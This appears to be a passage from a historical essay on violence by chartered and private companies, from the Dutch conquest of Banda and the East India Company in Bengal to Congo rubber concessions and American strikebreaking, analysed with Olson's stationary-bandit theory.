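Many writers, including Van Ittersum, say that only about 1,000 of some 15,000 inhabitants remained on the islands. Hsu traces the popular version of this claim to a 1978 book by Willard Hanna, in which Hanna gives no source for the number of survivors. The figure of 15,000 goes back to a Dutch report of 1599 and may include visiting merchants waiting for the wind to change. The population may also have fallen during the Dutch blockades before 1621. In company records, Coen put the number of islanders killed and captured at 1,200 and Sonck at 1,615. Hsu's table lists a total population of 1,900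 for 1621, excluding company employees.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the company killed or captured fewer than 2,000 people and about 1,900 remained, that makes fewer than 4,000 in total. Either the islands had far fewer than 15,000 people by 1621, or up to 11,000 fled or starved. The company's count of its victims would have missed people who died in the mountains, so the death toll was probably much higher. The difference between 15,000 and 1,000 overstates the deaths, because it includes everyone who was deported or escaped.

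*Genocide in the Spice Islands* (2023) calls the conquest a genocide. Hsu thinks the records do not support the word, and points out that some islanders came back from exile in 1622 and lived under the Dutch as free people. But a lower death toll would not settle the argument. The company killed the islands' leaders, deported their families and gave their land to strangers, which can destroy a society even when many of its members survive elsewhere.

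Banda also reveals a gap in Olson's theory. Olson expects a ruler who means to stay, a stationary bandit, to keep people alive and productive, but this restraint seems to protect only people the ruler cannot replace. The company meant to stay on Banda, but the islands' wealth was in their nutmeg trees, and even a child can pick nutmeg with a long bamboo fork, a basket and a knife. The company could therefore replace the islanders without losing much of the crop. By Hsu's figures, it shipped about 72,000 catties of nutmeg in 1622 (a catty is roughly 600 grams) and about 54,000 in 1638, when the slave plantations were well established. Stocks from before the conquest may have swelled the first figure, but the company usually had too much spice in these years and ran short only in 1623 and 1624.

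### The English company and the Mughals

History Today's *India versus the East India Company* calls the English company an armed bureaucracy and argues that violence was part of its structure and culture from the start. This fits the record better than Cartwright's description, in *The Armies of the East India Company*, of its early arrangements in India as "entirely peaceful". By 1609 the Dutch were accusing an English captain of selling guns to the Bandanese. The English company's merchant ships typically carried 30 to 36 cannon, and it finished its first Indian fort, at Madras, in 1644.

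In India it traded mostly by permission. The Mughal emperor ruled about 100 million people and had hundreds of thousands of cavalrymen. Phillips and Sharman describe a series of bargains between the company and the Mughals that benefited both sides.

In the 1680s the English East India Company wanted better terms of trade in Bengal, and its leading director, Josiah Child, believed that a show of force would get them. In 1686 the company sent warships and several hundred soldiers. They raided ports and seized Indian ships, but failed to hold any ground in Bengal. In 1689 a fleet allied with the emperor Aurangzeb landed troops on Bombay and besieged the English in their fort. The company asked for pardon, which Aurangzeb granted in 1690 on condition that it pay a fine of 150,000 rupees and return what it had taken.

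Under English law the company was entitled to fight this war, since the Crown had delegated that power to it. But the Mughals were strong enough to punish the company, which restrained it, whereas no one in Banda could restrain the Dutch. Aurangzeb also let the company go on trading, presumably because the trade was useful to him. Although the company still had its charter, its guns and its wish for profit, it fought no war on this scale against an Indian ruler for the next half-century.

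### Plassey and the taxes of Bengal

Aurangzeb died in 1707, and his successors gradually lost control of the provinces. *The Company's Sword* (Welsch, 2022) argues that provinces such as Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad became more independent because their own governments were growing stronger, and it rejects the view that the company filled a gap left by anarchy. New powers such as the Marathas and Mysore also built large armies. The company now faced several capable rival states instead of one empire that could use its full strength against it. Each state was a weaker opponent than a united empire, and their rivalries gave the company possible allies.

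In 1756 Siraj ud-Daula, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the English East India Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a company clerk who had become a soldier, recaptured it and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June 1757. Clive had about 3,000 men against an army many times larger, but he had made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals, who kept his troops out of the battle and became nawab afterwards. The contest formula from the previous section, which assumes that soldiers fight for their own side, would give Clive almost no chance of winning.

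The next war grew out of private trade by the company's employees. They claimed that the company's exemption from customs duties also covered their own trade inside Bengal, so they could undersell Indian merchants who paid the duties. In Lane's terms, they were collecting a protection rent. A later nawab, Mir Qasim, responded in 1763 by abolishing the duties for everybody, which removed the employees' advantage, and war followed. In 1764 the company defeated Mir Qasim and his allies, including the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II, at Buxar.

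As a condition of peace, the company demanded the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa. The emperor Shah Alam granted it in 1765, formally appointing the company to an office. But Warren Hastings, later the company's first governor-general, acknowledged that its original title to Bengal came "from the sword alone".

Traders who fight have to cover the cost from their profit on goods, and a long war can easily exceed that profit. The 1765 grant let the company pay its soldiers out of Indian taxes and use them to win more taxable land. For this reason, *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788* (Bérubé, 2020) treats revenue and violence as two parts of one system. By the end of the eighteenth century the company was spending half its income on its armed forces. By 1805 it had more than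 150,000 troops, more than Britain's own standing army. Cartwright gives figures for 1823 that add up to about 237,000, and a later peak of 280,000. Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, outnumbered British ones by about seven to one.

The English company was already willing to fight the Mughals in 1686, when it was far weaker than in the late eighteenth century. The most important changes between those dates were that its opponents were no longer united and that victory now brought in taxes. Religious or national feeling may also have made British officials readier to conquer.

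### Control at a distance

The directors of both companies had to govern by letter, which was slow. The Gentlemen XVII wrote to Coen about his appointment in October 1617, and he received the news in late April 1618. A question and its answer could therefore take a year even if everybody replied at once. In February 1764 the English directors ordered their employees to give up the inland trade that had angered Mir Qasim, but the war had started the previous summer.

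Distance gave officials freedom, but they used it in different ways. *Communication, administration and secrecy* describes a later Dutch governor-general, Joan Maetsuycker, who referred many decisions to the directors, even minor ones about the size of forts. Coen was much less patient, but distance explains only part of what happened in Banda. The directors had asked for a monopoly and hoped for conquest, and their later criticism was of Coen's severity. Bengal is a better example of officials going further than their employers wanted.

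The English company paid its employees little and let them trade on their own account within Asia. Phillips and Sharman see this as clever management, since employees who owned shares and ran their own businesses had a reason to want the company to succeed. Veevers (2015), in *The Early Modern Colonial State in Asia*, describes the same people using the company's authority for their own benefit, building family networks across Asia and often ignoring or subverting orders from London. Both descriptions can be true. As long as the company only traded, an employee's private business probably helped it more than it hurt. Once the company had an army that could replace a nawab, an employee could make far more from a war than from any cargo.

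Clive received about £234,000 from Mir Jafar after Plassey, a fortune at the time. Other officials also took large presents each time the company installed a new nawab, while the company paid for the fighting.

Owners usually dismiss employees who disobey them, but money from India weakened that remedy in the English company. An official who had grown rich abroad could come home, buy shares and help choose the board that was supposed to supervise his successors. Veevers argues that Clive used his relatives and connections to gain control over the directors and make their policies serve his own interests in Bengal.

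Soldiers armed to coerce other people were another danger, because they could also coerce the company. In 1809 more than 90 per cent of the white officers in the company's southern territories mutinied and tried to overthrow the governor. Welsch argues that officers had long gained influence by presenting themselves as the only people who could keep the sepoys obedient.

Conquest did not make the companies financially secure. For most of the eighteenth century the Dutch company spent more on governing its territories than it earned from trade, and by 1800 it was bankrupt. The English company nearly collapsed in 1772, seven years after gaining the revenues of Bengal. It had to borrow from the British government, which began to supervise it more closely.

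### Bengal as a test of the stationary bandit

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that a ruler's income depends on the country's prosperity, so the English East India Company, as the ruler of Bengal, should have wanted Bengal to be rich. As a merchant, however, it wanted to buy Bengal's goods cheaply and keep competitors out. Smith believed that merchants could not think of themselves as sovereigns even after they had become sovereigns, and so they gave up a ruler's larger, lasting revenue for a trader's smaller profit.

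Smith worried more about the officials in India. Nearly all of them hoped to make a fortune and go home. Once an official had left with his money, Smith wrote, he was "perfectly indifferent though the whole country was swallowed up by an earthquake". Smith thought most people in their position would have behaved the same way, and he did not blame their characters.

He was also sceptical about the owners. A rich man might buy shares mainly for the vote that came with them, which gave him a say in who received the lucrative posts in India. If he could place his friends there for a few years, he had little reason to care about the dividend and even less to care about Bengal.

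Bengal is a useful test of Olson's claim that rulers who expect to stay take less, because the English East India Company had no plans to leave, while its officials did. By Olson's reasoning, the company should have protected taxpayers if its own long-term interests determined how it ruled, but taxed them heavily if its officials' short-term interests did.

Rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and famine followed in 1770. Nobody counted the dead. Hastings believed that at least a third of the people had died, and the common figure of 10 million comes from his estimate, but some later historians argue for a far lower number, perhaps one or two million. A ruler planning for the long term would have cut taxes sharply so that farmers could survive and plant again. But in 1772 Hastings reported to the directors that net revenue in 1771 had been higher than in 1768, before the famine. He explained that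 collectors had "violently kept up" the old level. One method was to make surviving villagers pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

This looks much more like a roving bandit than a stationary one. Alexander Dow, a former company officer, wrote in 1772 that the pursuit of revenue had ruined the people the company had conquered. As Bérubé notes, the company's political opponents used Dow's work, so it is not neutral evidence. Hastings's letter is harder to dismiss, because he was a company official writing to his employers.

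Smith's explanation fits these events, but it isn't the only possible one. Drought caused the harvest failure, and Smith claimed only that company employees' restrictions on the rice trade had "perhaps" helped turn a shortage into a famine. The company had also taken over an existing tax system that it barely understood, and its directors learned of the disaster months later. The company needed cash for its army and for dividends, and since 1767 it had owed the British government £400,000 a year. It also couldn't be sure of keeping Bengal, because members of Parliament were already questioning its right to the revenues. The need for money or the fear of losing Bengal could have led the company to plunder the province even if it hoped to stay.

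The Portuguese empire in Asia supports Smith's view that short terms matter. The Crown ruled directly, but its officials served for only three years. According to Phillips and Sharman, they often spent that time pocketing as much state income as they could. This suggests that short terms can lead to plunder under a king as well as under a company. Much of the loss fell on the king, who then could not afford a proper defence against the Dutch.

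This makes Olson's theory hard to apply, because it can explain either outcome. Someone who knows that Bengal suffered can call the official the real bandit, but could have credited the company's long horizon if Bengal had flourished. A fairer test is whether rule became milder when officials had less to gain from a quick fortune, and there is some sign that it did. Lord Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, paid officials much higher salaries and barred revenue collectors from private trade. In 1793 he fixed the land tax in Bengal permanently, so that landholders who improved their estates could keep the gains. Olson would expect this of a ruler who plans to stay. But Cornwallis set the tax high, and by then the British government was supervising the company, so longer horizons do not fully explain the change.

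## Rubber concessions: quotas enforced by armed guards

The rubber companies of the Congo Free State had to create a tax system almost from nothing, whereas the English East India Company had taken over a working one in Bengal. The Congo tax was payable in rubber, which in practice meant weeks of labour in the forest, and the companies had to make people do this work where no guard could watch them.

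### A forest that belonged to the king

The other European powers accepted Leopold's claim to the Congo in 1885 on the understanding that traders from every nation could operate there. To keep the claim, he had to show that a state existed there, which was expensive. In 1891 and 1892 he declared that all land, and any raw materials found on it, belonged to his state, so villagers who sold forest rubber to merchants were now selling state property (Lowes and Montero, *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, 2021).

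The invention of the pneumatic tyre had just made rubber valuable, but the state had too few people to collect it, so Leopold granted concessions to private companies. The two largest that focused on rubber, Abir and Anversoise, both date from 1892. Abir, originally the Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company, received the basin of the Maringa and Lopori rivers for 30 years, and Anversoise received the Mongala basin for 50. Abir had police powers in its territory, and the state supplied guns, ammunition and soldiers to help it set up its first posts.

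The state had delegated this force to the companies and had little reason to supervise it, since the only authority that could punish them was also their main owner. According to Lowes and Montero, the state took 2% of the companies' profits, and Leopold himself held a majority stake in both. In 1900, Abir's most profitable year, its dividends and taxes supplied about a tenth of the Free State's revenue.

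### Quotas and commissions

Abir placed one or two European agents at each post. The agents counted the adult men in the surrounding villages and set a quota, usually about 4 kilograms of dried rubber per man every two weeks. The villages also had to feed the post. Around Baringa, men spent about ten of every fourteen days in the forest looking for rubber.

Rubber was very profitable for the companies. Lowes and Montero report that its price rose from 6.20 francs per kilo in 1894 to over 10 francs in 1898, while a kilo cost the companies about 1.35 francs. Only about 0.25 francs of this went to the collector, in goods such as knives, salt or beads, and the rest went on transport, storage and export duty. A man who met his quota all year delivered 104 kilos, worth more than 1,000 francs in Europe, and received goods worth about 26 francs.

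Abir could have afforded to pay its rubber collectors much more. In 1903 the British consul Roger Casement paid ordinary labourers on his river steamer about 112 francs a year, including food money. At that rate, ten days' work in fourteen would have cost Abir about 0.77 francs per kilo of rubber instead of 0.25. At 1898 prices, the company could have paid collectors thirty times what it did and still covered its costs. Nobody knows what wage would have drawn enough men into the forest, since the work was miserable and most villagers hated it, but honest trade in rubber could probably have made money. By using force, the company could keep almost the whole price and demand more rubber than people would have chosen to collect.

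Abir's pay terms encouraged its agents to demand more rubber. An agent earned a salary of 1,800 francs a year plus a 2% commission on rubber. In 1903 the agent at Bongandanga earned 16,800 francs in commission, about nine times the basic salary. The company expected new agents to raise a post's output by between half a ton and three tons a month, and it made them pay for shortfalls out of their own earnings. Their contracts usually lasted three years, so an agent who doubled the quota could collect the commission and leave a ruined district to his successor.

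### The guards

A typical post had 25 to 80 "post sentries" with modern rifles and another 65 to 100 "village sentries", who lived in the villages and had older muzzle-loading guns. By 1903 Abir had 49 posts. If every post had this many sentries, the company had about 4,400 to 8,800 armed men. That year, a single post received 17,600 rifle cartridges.

The companies recruited sentries from other parts of the Congo because outsiders were more willing to use violence against the villagers. They fined, flogged or dismissed sentries when villagers missed their quota. The job was still popular because sentries could take food and women from the villages they guarded. Many left after a year with several wives, whom they then sold.

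The head sentry in each village, the *kapita*, set out to replace its leaders. He recruited eight to ten bodyguards, made respected men carry rubbish alongside slaves, and whipped or killed those who challenged him. Lowes and Montero note that some sentries began settling family disputes, which lineage headmen had previously done. Chiefs who cooperated could keep their positions, but they were now responsible for the village's rubber.

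Everyone in this chain, from the agent to the chief, suffered if deliveries fell short, and hardly anyone suffered for using violence. Because the company weighed the rubber, agents could not fake deliveries the way Wells Fargo's staff faked accounts to meet their targets. They could increase deliveries only by paying people more, which reduced the profit, or by frightening them more.

### Why the companies took hostages

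The companies imprisoned rubber collectors' families to make the men meet their quotas. Guards could watch workers on a plantation, but they could not follow every collector searching for vines across miles of forest, and a collector jailed for falling short could not gather rubber. In the labour-coercion model described earlier, force works only to the extent that the employer can hurt a worker before he gets away. Holding a collector's family hostage meant the companies could still hurt him when he was out of sight.

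Casement saw the system in use at an Abir post in 1903. The agent apologised for having no meat to offer him and said he would have to send out and catch women that night. According to Casement's report, three armed guards then marched a group of men carrying food towards the "maison des otages", or hostage house. At eight that evening, just after the Sunday service, sentries led a group of women past the mission church. The agent seems to have regarded this as routine administration, since he discussed it openly with a foreign official.

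Later, agents often imprisoned the chief instead. One post held 44 chiefs in July 1902. Prison conditions were lethal. In 1899, the posts at Bongandanga and Mompono each recorded three to ten deaths a day.

Leopold answered Casement's report by appointing a Commission of Enquiry, which largely confirmed it. Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Crime of the Congo* (1909), part of his campaign against Leopold, quotes the commission's finding that holding women hostage, flogging rubber collectors and forcing chiefs to do servile labour "were the rule commonly followed" at the Abir posts it visited.

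The commission also wrote that the state had banned hostage-taking long before "without being able to suppress it", which would make the practice a failure of enforcement. Conan Doyle replied that the state had ordered it in a private circular. The state's own conduct supports him. Around Lake Mantumba, which the government exploited directly, an official told Casement that he locked up one man for every ten rations missing from a village's weekly delivery of fish. A government that used this method at its own stations is unlikely to have been trying to stop it elsewhere. The profit motive of private shareholders was also not essential to the system, because salaried officials ran much the same one.

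The quotas also kept people from taking other work. In a village on the lake, Casement offered six young men good wages to join his steamer. The chief threatened to have them tied up, because he owed 600 rations of fish a week and officials had already flogged him for falling short. Casement admitted that the chief's argument was reasonable and paid him enough to hire replacements. In the rubber concessions, too, the companies held chiefs responsible for the quotas of people who had moved away, which gave chiefs a reason to stop anyone from leaving.

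### Killings and severed hands

Punishments for falling short of the rubber quota included whipping with the *chicotte* (a strip of hippopotamus hide), burning with gum from the copal tree, and death. To stop soldiers from wasting ammunition, their superiors demanded a human hand for every bullet fired. A soldier who had missed, or had used the bullet to hunt, could account for it by cutting off a living person's hand.

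In May 1904 Abir guards arrived early at a village and found the rubber not yet ready. They killed the wife and five-year-old daughter of a man named Nsala, along with a boy, and took ten villagers captive. Nsala carried his daughter's severed hand and foot to a nearby mission, where the missionary Alice Seeley Harris photographed him looking at them. The attack was pointless for the company, since the rubber was on its way. It is easier to explain as the result of armed men having power over a village with nobody to punish them than as a calculated attempt to increase output.

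The death toll is very uncertain. Historians have estimated that the population of the whole Congo fell by about 10 million, or roughly half, between 1880 and 1920, but other estimates are as low as 1.2 million, and nobody had counted the population at the start. These figures include deaths from disease and hunger as well as a fall in births, all of which the rubber system contributed to. Men who spent most of their time in the forest could not tend their fields, sentries stole livestock, and hungry people were more likely to die of sleeping sickness. No one can say how much of the colony's loss the companies caused.

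### Vines that ran out

Abir exhausted its territory in about 13 years, although it had a 30-year grant and no competitors. Those conditions gave it reason to plan ahead, like Olson's stationary bandit, who leaves his victims enough to go on producing.

The rubber came mostly from *Landolphia*, a delicate vine that grew at roughly one per acre. Tapping it properly could mean climbing a tree and holding a pot under the cut for a whole day. Chopping the vine down and squeezing out the sap was quicker, but killed it. A man whose wife was in the hostage house had no reason to save the vine for next year. Some villagers destroyed vines on purpose, hoping the company would leave once the rubber was gone. Within 18 months of the post at Basankusu opening, no vines were left within 10 kilometres of it.

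The directors knew that destructive harvesting threatened the rubber supply, and they banned it in 1892 and again in 1904. The state also ordered Abir to plant 150 rubber plants for every ton exported, later raising this to 500. By 1903 the Bongandanga post alone had more than a million plants. But the bans failed because collectors still had to meet their quotas. As the vines became scarcer, collectors took longer to find the same 4 kilos, and agents used more threats to get them.

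The company also had a good commercial reason to extract rubber quickly. Lowes and Montero point out that the Free State had a near-monopoly on natural rubber but would soon face competition from plantations elsewhere. Rubber left in the forest might sell for far less in ten years. The company had also recovered its initial investment by 1899, so it had little left to lose if the concession became worthless. Its long lease did not make it plan for the long term, because the rubber was running out, the price was likely to fall and the agents would soon go home.

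In the 1880s, followers of the Zanzibari trader Tippu Tip raided the eastern part of what became Abir's territory, taking hostages and ransoming them for ivory. Villagers there reportedly still preferred these raiders to the Free State. The raiders had to carry everything a long way home, so they took only ivory and slaves. The state had steamboats, so it could profit from rubber, a cheap, bulky product that needed constant labour. Olson's Chinese peasants preferred a warlord who stayed to bandits who passed through, but these villagers preferred the raiders because the state that stayed wanted their time as well as their goods.

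By 1905 the vines of the upper Congo basin were nearly exhausted, and criticism in Europe was growing. Both companies gave up their concessions in 1906, two years before Belgium took over the colony.

### Villages on either side of the border

Lowes and Montero used the concession borders to measure some of the long-term damage. Normally it is hard to tell whether a company harmed a district or chose one that was already different. But Leopold's officials knew little about the interior when they drew these concessions, so they based the borders on river basins, with a buffer of 25 kilometres in Abir's case. The borders do not follow the boundaries of ethnic groups or present-day provinces, so whether a village near the edge fell inside or outside was close to accidental.

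This makes the border a natural experiment. Lowes and Montero used health surveys from 2007 and 2014 and estimated an equation that, slightly simplified, is:

y = α + γ × Inside + f(distance to the border) + controls + error

Here y is an outcome such as years of schooling, and Inside is 1 for people in the former concessions and 0 for everyone else. The function f allows outcomes to change gradually with distance from the border, along a separate line on each side. The number of interest is γ, the sudden jump in the outcome at the border. Geography or culture cannot produce a jump if it changes only gradually across the border.

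These are the results for people living within 100 kilometres of the border:

| Outcome | Difference just inside the border | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | 1.4 fewer | 5.1 |
| Able to read at least part of a sentence | 15 percentage points lower | 46.5% |
| Household wealth score | about 26% lower | not in natural units |
| Women's height for age | 9 percentile points lower | 26th percentile |
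| Children's height for age | 9 percentile points lower | 25th percentile |

The differences are large, but the estimates are imprecise. The sample has over 4,000 people but only 85 survey locations, and the margin of error for the schooling gap runs from about 0.2 to 2.6 years. When Lowes and Montero compared only people closer to the border, the gaps widened somewhat.

They also tested other explanations. Rainfall, altitude and malaria risk do not change abruptly at the concession boundary. Evidence on society before the concessions is thinner, with some measures covering as few as seven ethnic groups. Because river basins might naturally differ from their surroundings, the researchers repeated the comparison for the country's other major basins, and most showed smaller gaps. They found no sign that missionaries or the later Belgian government had neglected the former concessions.

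In their *Web Appendix for Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, Lowes and Montero report that the former concessions have about 25% fewer people per square kilometre today than neighbouring areas. The gaps in schooling and wealth across the border are no smaller among younger people than among older people. Within the Abir concession, people who live near posts that delivered more rubber in the second half of 1904 are poorer now, although this is only a correlation, based on 16 survey locations.

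### Chiefs and trust

In 2015, Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town near the edge of the old Anversoise concession, to find out how 14 years of company rule could still matter a century later. Colonial officials founded the town in the 1920s, so nearly everyone there has family roots in another village. About half of the respondents traced theirs to a village inside the concessions.

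Chiefs in those villages were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected and more likely to have inherited their position. They also took less responsibility for roads, schools and settling disputes. This fits how the companies treated chiefs, removing those who resisted and keeping those who cooperated. The families of the chiefs who cooperated may have held on to power ever since.

Other research had linked the African slave trade to lower trust, but Lowes and Montero found, contrary to their expectations, that people with roots in the concessions trusted others more, felt closer to them and agreed more strongly that people should share their income. They suggest that villagers learned to rely on one another when their chiefs could no longer protect them. They also suggest this mutual help may have made it easier for bad chiefs to stay in office, because villagers depended less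 on their chiefs.

The experiments support this only in part. When participants could give money to a stranger, those from the concessions gave no more than others. In another game, participants decided how much of a stranger's earnings to take, and those from the concessions took about 5 percentage points more. Lowes and Montero interpret this as support for redistribution, but it could also mean less respect for other people's earnings.

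The children of migrants who left the concessions for Gemena had caught up in education and income, while keeping their stronger norms of sharing. This suggests that the lasting damage lies in the villages and how they are run rather than in the people who come from them.

### What the border cannot show about the violence

The study measures the combined effect of living inside a concession, which involved armed guards, captive chiefs, forced labour and no investment, so it cannot separate the effect of a killing from the effect of a bad chief. Lowes and Montero looked for detailed local records of violence and found none. Maps from 1905 show that company posts were more common inside the border, which confirms that the border mattered at the time, but they don't show how many victims there were.

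The study also cannot establish why guards killed or how many people they killed. The evidence on those questions is still testimony, official inquiries and the companies' own papers. Villages outside the border also experienced violence. Most of the Congo suffered some form of colonial extraction, so the difference between villages on either side of the border probably understates the harm compared with no extraction at all.

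The region's poverty changes abruptly at a boundary set in the companies' 1892 contracts, which weakens the excuse that this poverty came only from the region's climate, its remoteness or the bad governments that followed.

### Cartridges and rubber on the Mpoko

France copied Leopold's system in 1899, when it divided most of the French Congo among about forty companies. A French judicial inquiry into one of them, the Mpoko company, which worked in what is now the Central African Republic, found evidence of hundreds of killings. This finding is much firmer than any death toll for Leopold's Congo, because the investigators were trying to establish individual deaths.

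The company's accounts, almost as incriminating as the witnesses' testimony, showed a steady ratio between the cartridges it used and the rubber it obtained. This is strong evidence that shooting was a routine part of production. If guards had fired mainly to put down occasional revolts, ammunition use should have varied independently of rubber deliveries. The ratio cannot show how many people were shot, because guards could have used some of the cartridges for hunting.

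Abir could call on the Free State's army, the Force Publique, when villagers resisted. The Mpoko company acted largely without state forces, yet its concession was not much more peaceful. A company's own armed men were evidently enough to terrorise scattered villages. France had granted the company its exclusive territory, which kept out rival buyers, but the state seems to have contributed to the violence mainly by being absent until the investigators came.

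### A London company on the Putumayo

The Peruvian rubber trader Julio César Arana registered the Peruvian Amazon Company in London in 1907, with British directors on its board. The company collected rubber around the Putumayo, a tributary of the Amazon, in an area that both Peru and Colombia claimed and neither governed effectively.

Arana's business used methods close to those in the Congo, although it had developed them separately. Its station heads earned commissions on rubber, and their armed men forced Indigenous people to collect it, flogging, starving or killing those who brought too little. Some overseers came from Barbados and were therefore British subjects, which gave the British government a reason to send Casement to investigate in 1910. He estimated that at least 30,000 people had died over twelve years. As in the Congo, no reliable population count existed to check this against.

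Britain had one of the most capable governments in the world, but it had no police on the Putumayo. English law applied to the company's shares, accounts and directors. The violence had begun before the company moved its registration to London, and Casement found it continuing three years after the move. The directors knew little about what happened at the stations and had made little effort to find out. After the British government published Casement's report in 1912, a parliamentary committee criticised the directors for negligence, but no British court tried them for the killings.

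## Strikebreaking in the United States: hired force inside a working state

American employers hired armed men against their own workers from the 1870s to the 1930s, even though the United States had courts, sheriffs and soldiers within reach of most strikes. *Striking Deaths* (Lipold and Isaac, 2009) counts at least 1,129 deaths in strikes between 1877 and 1947, and police and soldiers did much of the killing.

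A strike puts pressure on an employer by stopping production, so it fails if the employer can bring in enough replacements. Strikers tried to keep replacements out by persuading or shaming them, blocking the gates, and sometimes beating or shooting them. Employers wanted guards to get the replacements through. This conflict was greatest in unskilled work. Millan and Saluppo, in *Strikebreaking and industrial vigilantism as a historical problem*, point out that unskilled strikers could win only by bringing out the whole workforce and keeping replacements out.

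### The market in guards and spies

Detective agencies such as Pinkerton and Baldwin-Felts sold employers guards and spies, and some agencies also supplied replacement workers. According to Millan and Saluppo, more than 270 American agencies were helping employers in strikes and lockouts (when an employer shuts workers out) in September 1914.

Some large firms had their own police. From the 1860s, Pennsylvania let railways, and then coal and iron companies, choose men whom the governor commissioned as police officers. The companies paid these officers and gave them orders. In 1919 these Coal and Iron Police helped crush a steelworkers' strike. In other coalfields, sheriffs deputised company guards or let coal companies pay deputies' wages.

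| Armed men | Who paid them | Who commanded them | Who could punish them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guards | The employer, through the agency | The agency and the employer's managers | The ordinary criminal courts |
| Commissioned company police | The employer | The employer's managers | The courts, and the governor, who could withdraw a commission |
| Deputised guards | Often the employer | The sheriff in law, often the employer in practice | The courts and the sheriff |
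| State militia, later the National Guard | The state | The governor | Military courts and the governor |

Unlike the East India companies, none of these forces had a right to make war. A guard who shot a striker without good cause was legally a criminal, but he was punished only if a local prosecutor charged him and a local jury convicted him. Employers who hired guards through an agency could also blame the agency for a shooting. A guard with a badge had further protection, because a striker who fought back was resisting an officer.

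Frank Murphy told senators in the Department of Justice's *Statement of the Attorney General* (1939) that some large corporations had long been "usurping the function of policing" with privately paid and armed guards. The phrase fits agency guards better than the Coal and Iron Police, because Pennsylvania had granted the latter their powers.

Spies relied on fraud more than force. A spy took a job in the plant, joined the union and won the members' trust, then reported their names to the employer, who could dismiss the organisers before a strike began.

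### Homestead, 1892

Henry Clay Frick, who ran Andrew Carnegie's steel company, wanted to cut pay rates at the Homestead works in Pennsylvania and stop bargaining with the skilled workers' union. When talks failed, he locked the workers out of the mill, which he had surrounded with a high fence, and hired 300 Pinkerton guards to hold it while he brought in replacements.

The Pinkerton guards came up the Monongahela River on barges before dawn on 6 July 1892. Armed workers met them at the landing, and they fought for much of the day until the guards surrendered. Earlier writers put the number of dead at between four and sixteen. After comparing their evidence, Lipold and Isaac conclude that eleven people died: three Pinkertons, six strikers and two sympathisers.

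After the workers defeated the company's private force, Governor Robert Pattison sent about 8,000 militiamen to take control of the town. Under their protection the company restarted the mill with replacements, and the strike collapsed in November. The troops decided the dispute whether or not Pattison favoured Frick, because the company needed only safe access to the mill. Prosecutors charged strike leaders with murder and treason, but juries acquitted those who stood trial for murder. Congress responded in 1893 with the Anti-Pinkerton Act, which barred the federal government from hiring Pinkerton and similar agencies but left private employers free to do so.

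### Ludlow, 1914

In September 1913, coal miners in southern Colorado went on strike for higher pay and recognition of their union. They also demanded that the companies obey the state's mining laws. The companies refused to negotiate and evicted strikers from company houses, so the union set up tent colonies, including one at Ludlow. The companies hired Baldwin-Felts detectives, who used an armoured car known as the "Death Special".

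After several shootings, Governor Elias Ammons sent in the National Guard. Many strikers welcomed the Guard at first, but Ammons later allowed it to escort replacement workers to the mines. By April 1914 the state was short of money and had withdrawn most of its troops. Many of the men who remained near Ludlow were mine guards and other company employees who had enlisted.

On 20 April these troops attacked the tent colony. Historians disagree about who shot first, though Lipold and Isaac write that the troops opened fire without provocation. Rifle and machine-gun fire killed five men and a boy, and eleven children and two women died when the tents burned. Armed miners then attacked mines across the region until President Woodrow Wilson sent federal troops. The whole conflict killed 74 people.

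Military courts acquitted the guardsmen who stood trial. A civilian jury convicted a strike leader, John Lawson, of murder, but Colorado's supreme court later overturned the verdict. The private guards and the public troops had been separate forces at Homestead, but at Ludlow a man who worked as a mine guard in the autumn could be serving as a soldier by the spring.

### What the La Follette Committee found

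Much of the evidence about this market comes from a Senate subcommittee that Robert La Follette Jr. of Wisconsin led from 1936. He and Elbert Thomas of Utah spent four years and $200,000 on the inquiry, according to Time's *Smothered in Aliens*. They could summon managers and agency staff to testify under oath, so the findings do not depend only on union complaints.

The Spectator (1937) reported the committee's figures on spying. General Motors paid detective agencies $994,855.68 between January 1934 and July 1936, including about $420,000 to Pinkerton. The committee estimated that all American employers together spent at least $80 million a year, but that estimate is much less certain than the General Motors figure. General Motors, one of the country's largest companies, spent about $385,000 a year, and it would take more than 200 companies spending that much to reach $80 million.

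Pinkerton admitted that 132 of its employees belonged to unions and that 47 of them held union office, six as president. In Hartford, Connecticut, a spy became secretary of a typewriter workers' union, and its paid membership fell from 2,500 to 75 in less than a year. A union in Flint, Michigan, shrank from 26,000 members in 1935 to 122 in 1936. The Spectator blamed officials who were working as spies, although some members may have left for other reasons.

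The spying went beyond unions. General Motors asked Pinkerton to spy on Chrysler's spies. During a 1935 strike in Toledo, Ohio, Pinkerton detectives working for General Motors followed the federal official trying to settle it and listened to his meetings from the next hotel room.

Employers also bought weapons. In March 1936 the United Press Association relayed a newspaper report based on sales files that senators had obtained from Federal Laboratories, a company that made tear gas and arranged gun sales. One steel company had ordered 47 revolvers when a strike threatened, and a Pittsburgh firm had ordered $3,391 worth of riot guns, gas masks and other equipment. These orders cost little compared with what General Motors spent on spies, but 47 revolvers could arm a sizeable guard force.

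*Tear Gas* (Feigenbaum 2017) describes how Amos Fries, head of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, promoted tear gas for civilian use after the First World War. Manufacturers sold it to police departments, prisons, the National Guard and private security firms. In 1927 the army tested a shell from the Lake Erie Chemical Company that guards were meant to fire into rioters' faces at short range. The testers reported that it would work against unarmed people but would stop a determined armed man only at point-blank range. The shell was therefore much better suited to breaking up a picket line than to defending a factory against gunmen.

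Employers had private arsenals, but the public police also used force against strikers. On Memorial Day 1937, Chicago police shot at a crowd of strikers and supporters near Republic Steel's South Chicago plant. Ten men died. Time reported that La Follette sent the Senate a report on the shooting when he asked for another $50,000 to continue his work.

### Counting the dead

The federal government kept no record of deaths in strikes. Lipold and Isaac started with six earlier surveys of labour violence, checked them against dozens of other historical works, and searched five national newspapers for reports of strikers killed. The newspaper search added 60 deaths. When sources disagreed, the two normally used the lowest figure unless there was strong evidence for a higher one, and they never assumed a wounded person had died.

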